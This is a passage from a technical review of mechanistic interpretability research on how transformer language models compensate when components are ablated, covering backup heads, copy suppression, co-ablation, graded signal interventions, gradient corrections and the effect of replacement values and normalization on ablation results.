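Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the remaining components compensated by about 0.55 logits, so the correct name's lead grew slightly. In the largest, the lead fell by about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release. Before the removal, copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model.

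To test whether larger models had lost their backups too, the researchers kept the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, using somewhat larger ablations and new sentences. The table shows how far the correct name's lead fell in three of the six models.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Drop with all components free to respond | Drop with backup heads held fixed | Drop with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
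|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12B model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the damage by 0.30, so their response had been reducing it. Yet the net response of all the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups was only 0.07. With both groups fixed, the drop was larger than the direct effect removed, so other parts of the model must have made the damage worse. A small $R_c$ can therefore occur when substantial helpful and harmful responses largely cancel. This is even clearer in the 2.8B model.

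A model can also compensate for heads that are degraded but not removed. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. Their comparison of model sizes covers one narrow task, and they ablated a few heads, whereas McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Their results therefore don't contradict the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model.

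### Why compensation arises

Nobody switches off a model's layers in normal use, so its ability to work without them looks like a waste of parameters. The proposed explanations differ partly because they address different kinds of compensation, and a model may learn backups for different reasons than it learns erasers.

The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 small, suspected that dropout had encouraged them to form. But dropout isn't necessary for compensation, because the model in the Hydra study compensated for ablation despite being trained without dropout. Dropout could still increase compensation, which would fit with GPT-2 tolerating layer deletion better than Pythia does.

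More direct evidence is scarce. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes versions of BERT-base and two Pythia models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The BERT models trained without dropout were easier to edit. We would expect this if dropout spreads information over more components, but ease of editing is a poor guide to how a model uses its parts. A researcher could test this properly by ablating the same components in matched models like these at each dropout rate and comparing $R_c$.

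*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one GPT-2 attention head grew as the model trained further on the name-choosing task. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit produced more backup heads, but does not test this. It measures compensation as an absolute amount, so if the head's direct effect grew during training, compensation could grow even if the fraction restored stayed the same.

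Dropout may even work against some kinds of erasure. GPT-2 and Phi were the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers, and the researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason. The lack of correction could also help to explain why GPT-2 tolerates deletion, even if it has no spares, because deleting a layer that corrects its neighbour leaves the neighbour's output uncorrected. But the families differ in many other ways, and no one has trained a matched pair of models with and without dropout to check.

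McGrath and colleagues speculate that models may be able to compensate for an ablated component because gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training. This would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and a model with backup components would lose less performance each time. Compensation would then be useful during training and remain afterwards only as a leftover. Supporting this idea would require following components through training, finding sudden failures, and showing that backups form in response. None of the experiments described here does so.

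Rushing and Nanda consider the possibility that transformers work by iterative refinement, where the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads might be able to make the same correction. The earliest one makes it, which removes the signal that would activate the others. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head makes the correction. No component would have to be a dedicated spare.

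They give several pieces of evidence for this. On ordinary text, backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is missing. On the name-choosing task, they also start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the primary heads normally read. Some heads also have less effect when an experimenter adds their output to their input. For one such head in GPT-2 Medium, the reduction was proportional to the amount added, as if the head's output were a signal that the task was already done.

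But other heads increase their effect under the same treatment, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The model also doesn't seem to compensate when the ablated heads are ones that look up the previous token or continue a sequence from earlier in the text, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as an informal observation. Some tasks may depend on a chain of specialised heads that later layers can't easily repeat.

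The correction between neighbouring layers could be another form of refinement. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but one. In OLMo 7B the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it. The experiments did not test whether the removed features really are the ones that don't fit the context.

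Erasers are already active in the intact model, so their response to ablation needs no separate explanation. Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea to compensation in general, arguing that ablation mostly removes opposition that was already there and doesn't activate anything new. That leaves the question of why a model would work against its own prediction.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead, read from the residual stream after each layer, rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, which have weaker suppression, the lead did not peak until the output. During training, the size of the overshoot and the strength of suppression roughly rose and fell together. This is a correlation across saved versions of four models, and the measured overshoot depends on how one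 reads the intermediate layers. The hypothesis also does not account for backups, which supplied the largest part of the compensation in GPT-2 XL.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look to the training data to explain why a model can do without a component that contributes to its answer. A text's overall topic affects its paragraphs, and these affect its words, so separate passages give independent evidence about the same topic. They argue that different components will specialise in different pieces of this evidence, so if one component is missing, the others still support the same answer.

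They trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial data with similar surface statistics, only one of which had this layered structure. Compensation for single heads appeared clearly with the layered data and hardly at all with the flat data. For whole layers, the difference was weak and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. At a larger scale, compensation appeared in a model trained on an artificial grammar with nested rules and in OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. It did not appear in a model trained on data where each token depends only on the few before it.

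These results fit the explanation, but the flat data in the small experiment didn't require the model to combine information across passages, so it may have had few heads whose function other heads could take over.

The theory also predicts more compensation than experiments have found. It assumes that each extra piece of evidence adds less to the correct token's score than the last, and concludes that removing a component that supplies such evidence does not lower the score on average. Diminishing returns alone don't imply this. For example, $\log(1+x)$ flattens as $x$ grows, but lowering $x$ always lowers it. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both found that the score usually falls, but by less than the component's direct effect.

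## Removing components together or by degrees

After a single complete removal, it can be hard to tell whether the components that respond were inactive backups or were already counteracting the removed one. Two newer kinds of experiment address this. One removes a component from the intact model, and then from a model that has already lost the components it might back up. The other leaves a component in place and gradually reduces its signal. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments, and they disagree most directly about a small circuit in GPT-2 small.

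### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for the name-choosing task. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The score is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", called the margin. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass this information to the last position. Three later heads, the name-movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

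When Wang's team removed the three name-movers, the model still favoured the correct name, and eight other heads in the last three layers copied it more strongly than before. They called these heads backup name-movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the removal and reports each group's direct effect on the margin:

| | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
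| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The margin also includes feed-forward layers and the embedding, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The model lost 2.52 logits of direct effect, but the margin fell by only 0.28. The eight backups supplied an extra 1.11, only about half of the compensation, and the direct effect of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16.

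Copy suppression probably explains part of the rest. McDougall and colleagues identified a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small in 2023. The head subtracts less from the score of "Mary" once the name-movers are removed, so the margin recovers somewhat without any head copying the name. This head is one of the 133, but the totals don't show how much of their change came from it. Copy suppression can't explain the backups' own contribution, which was positive before the removal and grew afterwards.

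### Removing a candidate twice

Co-ablation looks for backups by comparing each head's ablation effect in two states of the model. For this circuit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Set one head's output to zero, record how the logits change, and restore the head. Do this for each of the 141 heads that are not name-movers.
3. Remove the three name-movers together and record the new logits.
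4. With the name-movers still missing, remove each of the 141 heads in turn and record the further change.

The method needs a single number for the size of each change. If $v_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \Big\langle \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2 \Big\rangle, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

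where the angle brackets denote an average over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. A change that raises every logit equally therefore has size zero. A head's score is the size of its effect in step 4 minus the size in step 2. A head that matters equally in both states scores about zero, while a backup gets a high score. The researcher doesn't have to specify the correct answer, but does have to supply the primary set, in this case the name-movers.

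Removing whole groups shows why the second state is necessary. The table gives the fall in the margin.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name-movers or the backups alone has roughly the effect that the separate effects of the group's members would suggest. Removing both groups has almost twice the effect their separate effects would suggest, whereas the effects of a random group of the same size roughly add up. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 while the name-movers are present and 1.02 once they are gone, and the difference of 0.72 is the two groups' interaction in the interaction decomposition.

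Removing all eleven heads still leaves half of the margin, although their direct effects in the intact model add up to 3.09. Other components must have made up about 1.8 of that, whether by copying the name or by suppressing it less.

Ranking the 141 heads by their scores recovers most of the backups. The ranking has an AUC of 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time (chance would be 50%). Among rankings based only on importance in the intact model, the best uses gradients and reaches 0.665, while single ablation reaches 0.603. Using only the effects measured after the name-movers are removed gives 0.758, so the subtraction improves the ranking considerably. The ranking is weaker at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are on Wang's list.

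Testing against Wang's list of backups risks circularity, because Wang's team identified them by how their direct effects changed after the name-movers were removed. This favors any method that looks for changes after the same removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore builds a second list from the intact model alone, of heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little. Three of its five heads are also on Wang's list. Co-ablation finds all five with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation.

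The backups can also be detected in the intact model, without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name-movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gives 0.96. These scores are partly due to depth, because all the backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, the two scores fall to 0.78 and 0.79, while co-ablation still reaches 0.91. The backups are therefore not perfectly dormant, unlike the backup in the same paper's proof.

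### Other primary sets and other models

The increased importance of these heads would not show that they back up the name-movers if any disturbance of the same size had the same effect. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new sentences, compared with 0.94 for the name-movers, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Adding one unrelated head to the name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74, so the result also depends on identifying the primary set correctly.

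The researchers also tested whether the backups' response affects the margin by removing the name-movers while holding the eight backups at their intact outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added directly, presumably because later components compensated in turn. When the researchers kept every normalization scale at its intact value, the backups retained 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983, so normalization is not the main cause of that growth either.

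Evidence from other models is weaker. Nobody has a list of their backups, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a different task, in which a model reads a random sequence of tokens twice and has to predict the repeat. The primary set is each model's four strongest induction heads, which look up what followed the previous occurrence of a token. The researchers removed these together with ten heads chosen by co-ablation. In all eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, this did more damage than removing the induction heads with ten random heads.

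But a head that is important in the intact model would also pass this test. Averaged over model families, removing the ten heads chosen by co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, and removing those chosen by a gradient score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much. In three of the eight models, removing heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than removing those chosen by co-ablation.

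A more direct check in GPT-2 small, covering four primary sets with different functions, compared each head's growth with the damage from holding that head at its intact output. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so growth is a poor guide to how much an individual head compensates. All these results concern attention heads. The researchers applied the score to groups of feed-forward neurons only to check that the method would run.

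### Turning a signal down and into reverse

Ahmad and colleagues include feed-forward neurons in their study of true-or-false verdicts, which used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts, and kept only the pairs the model judged correctly. The score is how much higher the model rates the words for the correct verdict than those for the wrong one.

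They call the one or two neurons that carry about half of each model's verdict the core. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied how much of the difference between true and false each one expressed. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The paper calls $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which is the same for both statements and so carries no information about which one is true. At −1 it has its activation for the partner statement.

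Any ordinary ablation also corresponds to a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of 2 on the false one, which doubles the signal.

At each dose, they measured the contributions of later neurons and of other directions within attention and feed-forward layers. They gave each direction the activation it would have on the partner statement under the same treatment, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. A positive result, $E_r$, means that direction $r$ supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They found that

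$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a separate intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ for true and false statements. A direction with a positive slope $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which contributes less as the core's signal fades. One with a negative slope contributes more, and they call it a counterweight. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. There were 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

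The count of 68 shows only that these directions respond to the core. Ahmad and colleagues tested separately whether the response is a straight line. They fitted a line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's full range, and the predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. However, both new doses lie between fitted ones, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. The response flattens beyond a dose of −1, so they claim a straight line only between −1 and 1.

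The response tends to be stronger, with a steeper slope, when the core's output direction more closely matches the weights through which a later direction reads the residual stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This makes it less likely that the response is an artefact of the intervention. But the match predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it does not predict compensation specifically. The response also appears in the models before instruction tuning.

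In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the responding directions compensated for only 6–11% of what the intervention on the core had removed from the verdict. The study covers one task, with the answer read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also caution that the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to the directions they selected, and that other directions may take part.

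### Recruited backups or released opposition

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes compensation as dormant backups becoming active when the primary heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that removal only releases existing opposition, and they also apply this explanation to the indirect-object circuit. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach follow the straight-line law, all with negative slopes.

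But a negative slope doesn't mean that a component opposes the answer. Its contribution in the intact model is $\mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be positive even if $\gamma_r$ is negative. The backup name-movers are an example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that as the name-movers' outputs shrink from full strength to zero in steps of a quarter, the average loss from removing one backup rises from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. If full strength is a dose of 1 and zero is a dose of 0, this is almost exactly a line with an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of −0.06. The backups are counterweights by the formal definition, yet on average they support the correct name at every step. A group average could hide a head that opposes the correct name, but at least one backup clearly doesn't, since its direct effect was 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the removal.

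The same figures also fit poorly with the idea of a dormant backup. These heads contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model and respond as soon as the name-movers weaken by a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues expect a component that switches on to stay at its resting level until the loss reaches some threshold, and there is no sign of a threshold here. However, a straight line can't separate the two accounts, because a component that does more of the same work as the shortfall grows also produces a straight line.

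The feed-forward neurons fit the opposition account better. For each model, the table shows the contribution of the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues highlight, summed over true and false statements. The middle column is the average of the other two, as a linear relationship implies.

| Model | Core intact (dose 1) | Core neutral (dose 0) | Core reversed (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
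| Gemma | −2.14 | −0.52 | 1.09 |
| Qwen | −5.74 | −3.38 | −1.01 |
| Mistral | −1.52 | −0.72 | 0.07 |

At dose 0, the core gives these neurons no information about whether the statement is true. A backup with its own route to the answer should support the correct verdict there, but all four neurons still oppose it. They probably also oppose the true-false signal from other components, since the core carries only about half of it. At dose −1, where the core's signal is wrong, three of them support the correct verdict, as we would expect from neurons that oppose whatever the core signals. The Qwen neuron starts to support it only at doses beyond −1, outside the range where the activations are natural. Some directions in Llama had almost no effect in the intact model and a positive effect later, as a backup would, but their contributions were mostly around 0.01 logits.

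Gupta and colleagues found both kinds of response in one model, GPT-2 XL. A single component can also show both. In GPT-2 small, the head that fitted none of the four simple circuits opposed the correct name at first, but supported it once the name-movers were removed.

The way each study chose its components probably contributed to the disagreement. Co-ablation ranks heads by how much the square of their effect grows. If we applied that rule to the margin alone, the head whose effect went from −0.36 to 0.24 would rank low despite helping, because the square of its effect shrank from 0.13 to 0.06. Ahmad and colleagues give the same name to every direction with a negative slope, whether it opposes the answer or supports it.

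Holding a component at its intact output would not show whether it is a backup or an opponent. A held opponent goes on opposing, so the score falls just as it does when an experimenter prevents a backup from responding. It would be more informative to report each component's contribution both in the intact model and when the primary signal is absent but not reversed. If opposition in the intact model fades to nothing without the primary signal, that suggests release, while support that remains suggests a separate source of information. For the backup name-movers, an experimenter could then test that source by blocking their attention to "Mary" while the name-movers are missing. If they act as backups, most of their contribution should disappear.

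### Adjusting gradients for compensation

Removing components in combination takes many runs of the model. Gradient methods take much less computation because a single backward pass estimates the effect of every component. They multiply the change in a component's output by the derivative of the score with respect to that output. The derivative gives the effect of a small change to one component while the rest of the model responds, so compensation can make an important component look unimportant with these methods too.

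*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which changes the backward pass to account for some of this compensation. It focuses on compensation inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so lowering the attention score of one token shifts weight to the others. If two tokens carry the same information and each receives half the weight, suppressing one shifts its weight to the other, so the head's output changes only if both are suppressed.

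The derivative shows the same problem. Let $s_j$ be the weight on token $j$, $a_j$ the attention score that determines it, and $g_j$ the derivative of the model's output score $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the tokens with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero and the derivative is close to zero, even though the head depends on those tokens.

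GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07 at the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used. If only the first two tokens are useful, with $g = 1$ for each and 0 for the third, the right-hand side of the formula rises from 0.005 to 0.031 for either of them.
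- It treats the normalization scale as fixed, so that rescaling can't hide part of a component's effect.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, their product at $x = 3$ is 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate of the effect of setting $x$ to zero is 360. This corrects double counting, which is a separate problem from compensation.

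Edin and colleagues report that GIM averaged 2.13 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, while the next best method with results on every task averaged 1.56. This score reflects how much of a model's performance survives when only the selected connections remain, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On the benchmark's other main measure, GIM did about as well as an existing method. The researchers also removed GIM's three changes one at a time in tests of how well it identifies the input words that matter. Removing the temperature adjustment usually did the least harm, so most of the improvement in those tests seems to come from the other two changes, which they took from earlier work.

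Edin and colleagues call the temperature adjustment a naive solution because it assumes that a change to a component always affects all the interacting attention scores together. If the change would affect only one score, the ordinary gradient is the right measure and GIM overstates the effect. GIM also doesn't specifically correct for backup heads or opposing neurons in later layers, so it doesn't replace experiments that remove components together.

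## How the choice of replacement value changes the result

Every ablation removes the information in a component's output and puts a substitute in its place. Later components process the substitute as they would any other output, so the substitute itself can make the model perform worse.

### One component, three replacements

Suppose a component writes 5 on texts whose next token is "A" and 3 on texts whose next token is "B", and the two kinds of text are equally common. Its output $c$ is a constant 4 plus an informative part of +1 or −1. Training adjusted the later weights to offset the constant, so "A" leads "B" by $2(c-4)$ logits, which is 2 on A texts and −2 on B texts.

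| Replacement | Value inserted | Loss on A texts | Loss on B texts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 3, as appropriate | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Zero | 0 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 5 or 3 at random | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

None of the three replacements carries any information about the text. Without that information, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, which the model reaches by giving each token a probability of one half. Losing the information therefore raises the loss by 0.57, and any further increase comes from the inserted value. Zero ablation adds 3.31 because the later weights turn a 0 into a near-certain prediction of "B". Resample ablation inserts only values that the component actually produces, but half of them come from the wrong kind of text, which adds 0.43.

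The mean is the best constant here only because the example is symmetrical. If the component wrote 1 instead of 3 on B texts, the mean would be 3 and mean ablation would give a loss of 1.13, but inserting 4 would still give 0.69.

Mean ablation also leaves in place whatever the reference inputs have in common. A component that detects English writes much the same output on every English prompt, so replacing that output with its average over English prompts changes almost nothing. Replacing it with an average over prompts in many languages could reveal a large effect.

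In GPT-2 small, the replacement value affects how well single ablations identify the backup name-movers in the indirect-object circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an AUC of 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resample ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. Co-ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all three. It inserts the same value before and after removing the primary heads, then subtracts one effect from the other, so harm that occurs in both states cancels.

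Replacement values matter even more in tests of whole circuits, where researchers keep a small set of connections and replace the signals through all the others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces these signals with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used averages instead, circuits for a task involving Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. In models without the paper's special training, the circuits that withstood a change of replacement value generally kept most of the model's connections, which left less to replace.

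The choice of replacement value can also determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. Under resample ablation, they worked significantly better in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it vanished and even reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the small advantage came from the resampled values, not from real specialization.

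### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson separate the two sources of damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The misleading information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components. Such a conflict may give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

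Their method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(M(x \mid c := a),\, M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x \mid c:=a)$ is its prediction when the component's output is set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two predictions. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the researchers start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

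No input-independent replacement can do less damage on average than optimal ablation, which inserts the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each insert a constant too, and it can't do less damage than the best one. Resample ablation inserts a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing. Optimal ablation may still involve some spoofing, since every possible value might mislead the later layers a little.

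Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using the name-choosing task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. So at least 89% of the median component's zero-ablation effect came from the value inserted.

The definition guarantees that optimal ablation will measure a smaller effect, but not that it will rank components better. To test the rankings, the paper compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different random names. This keeps most of the context and removes the information the task requires. Optimal ablation had the highest rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, at 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero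 ablation. Counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard, because its replacement still depends on the input and may reveal useful information. Suitable pairs of inputs are also hard to construct for many tasks.

The ablation method also changes conclusions about circuits. The best circuit with 1,000 connections that Li and Janson found for the name-choosing task had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The circuit that Wang's team had mapped by hand also looked much better under optimal ablation. Automated searches found circuits of the same size with only 29% lower loss, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss than the hand-mapped one.

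However, a fitted constant can itself help the model perform the task. In one of the two tasks, the model completes a range of years such as "from 1812 to 18" with a number above 12. A constant that promotes large numbers would help on nearly every prompt, even though it carries no information about the particular year. The tendency to choose large numbers could then be attributed to the circuit when it came from the constant. A constant can help less in the other task, because the names vary between prompts.

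Causal tracing also depends on the replacement, because it hides the subject of a sentence by adding noise to its embeddings. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimized constant instead and repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL. At the last token, the largest effect of restoring five neighbouring attention layers rose from 20.2% to 42.6% of the lost probability, while the average effect in a range of middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Adding noise had apparently produced small effects in many layers that contributed little.

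Optimal ablation has not become the standard method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on counterfactual replacements and includes mean and optimal ablation as baselines. The paper cites the argument that counterfactual replacements use only values the component would actually produce, whereas an optimal constant could be one no input produces. It also points out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model can tell the correct name from a random name, which is easier than telling it from another name in the sentence.

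### How normalization rescales what remains

Ablating a component can change a token's score even if no later component changes its output, because removing part of the final vector also changes the scale the model divides the rest by.

Let $s$ be the predicted token's logit in the intact model, after subtracting the average logit, and let $D$ be the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose zero ablation changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ and no other component reacts. Before the scale changes, $s - D$ remains. The new division multiplies this by $\sigma/\sigma'$:

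$$s' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(s - D)$$

The ablation effect is $s - s'$, so the compensation from normalization is

$$R_{\text{norm}} = D - (s - s') = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(s - D)$$

This effect can be large because the factor applies to the entire remaining logit. If $s = 10$ and $D = 0.5$, a 5% fall in the scale offsets the whole direct effect ($0.0526 \times 9.5 = 0.5$). Rushing and Nanda consider a fall of about this size unsurprising for a head in the last layer. A larger fall would raise the token's logit. They found that zero-ablating one last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

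The scale usually falls because the component's output was part of the vector's length. If $q$ is the rest of the final vector, removing $c$ reduces the squared length by

$$\|q + c\|^2 - \|q\|^2 = \|c\|^2 + 2\,q\cdot c$$

This is positive unless the component strongly opposed the rest of the vector. Resample ablation replaces the output with another, often of similar length, so the scale falls mainly when the original output was better aligned with the rest of the vector than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda measured how often the scale fell for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. It fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The size of the change varies between heads, and for one head in GPT-2 small it was similar under all three methods.

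Rescaling multiplies every remaining logit by the same factor. This raises the probability of whichever token ranked first after the ablation, but it can't change the ranking or restore any missing information.

### Why estimates of the rescaling differ

Researchers have estimated how much normalization contributes in several ways, and the percentages are not comparable.

| Study | Intervention | What the percentage measures | Result |
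|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablate one head | Part of the head's direct effect that rescaling offsets | About 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero-ablate ten heads | Part of the total compensation | About 14% |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zero-ablate three heads | Part of the backups' growth that disappears when scales are held fixed | 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the signal of one or two neurons | Part of the change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

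The 30% is an average over many heads and layers, again on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Because some ratios were extreme, Rushing and Nanda set those below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of the direct effect on most tokens, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They also describe the figure as up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different ratio. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 1.0, total compensation is 0.6 and rescaling supplies 0.3, then rescaling offsets 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the compensation.

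Ahmad and colleagues asked whether rescaling could explain why later neurons stop opposing the correct verdict when the core neurons' signal weakens or reverses. Rescaling alone would multiply a neuron's original contribution $E^0$ by a factor $g$, changing it by $(g-1)E^0$. The largest share of the change that rescaling could explain was in a Qwen neuron that contributed −2.86 on true statements. With $g$ at 0.890, rescaling would change that contribution by 0.315, about 4.5% of the actual change of 6.94. This was at the most extreme dose they used, and within the natural range of activations the share never exceeded 0.6%. Multiplying by a positive number also can't turn opposition into support, as happened with this neuron.

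These results are consistent with the 30%. Rushing and Nanda's factor multiplies the whole remaining logit, which is often much larger than the direct effect they divide by. Ahmad and colleagues' factor multiplies only one neuron's contribution. Their experiment also swapped a signal instead of deleting an output, so the final vector did not have to shrink, and in some cases it grew. They caution that their result does not apply to deletion. The 4.5% comes from three highlighted neurons in three of their four models, with 50 pairs of statements per model.

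The test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* does involve deletion. With the scales held fixed, the backups' average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, and the average for other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore made all the heads look more important once the name-movers were gone, so holding the scales fixed separated the backups from the others more clearly. The growth score uses squared changes in the logits, so the 19% drop in the backups' growth doesn't mean that rescaling accounts for 19% of the compensation in logits.

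### A huge effect without a specific role

Spoofing and rescaling can also make the opposite error, making a component look essential to a task when it contributes nothing specific to it. Single numbers in the residual stream are extreme examples. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of these numbers are up to 100,000 times as large as others. They appear at particular tokens, often the first in the text, and stay nearly constant whatever the text is about.

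Setting four of these entries to zero in Llama-2-7B cut its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from about 69% to 37%. Setting the same entries to their mean values left accuracy essentially unchanged. The model therefore depends on the typical values of these entries, but not on their small variations from one text to another.

Normalization could explain part of the collapse, because it divides a vector by its scale. In a made-up vector with 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest about 0.5 in size, the scale is about 31. Removing the large entry would reduce the scale to about 0.5, so the next layer would receive every other entry at about 60 times its usual size.

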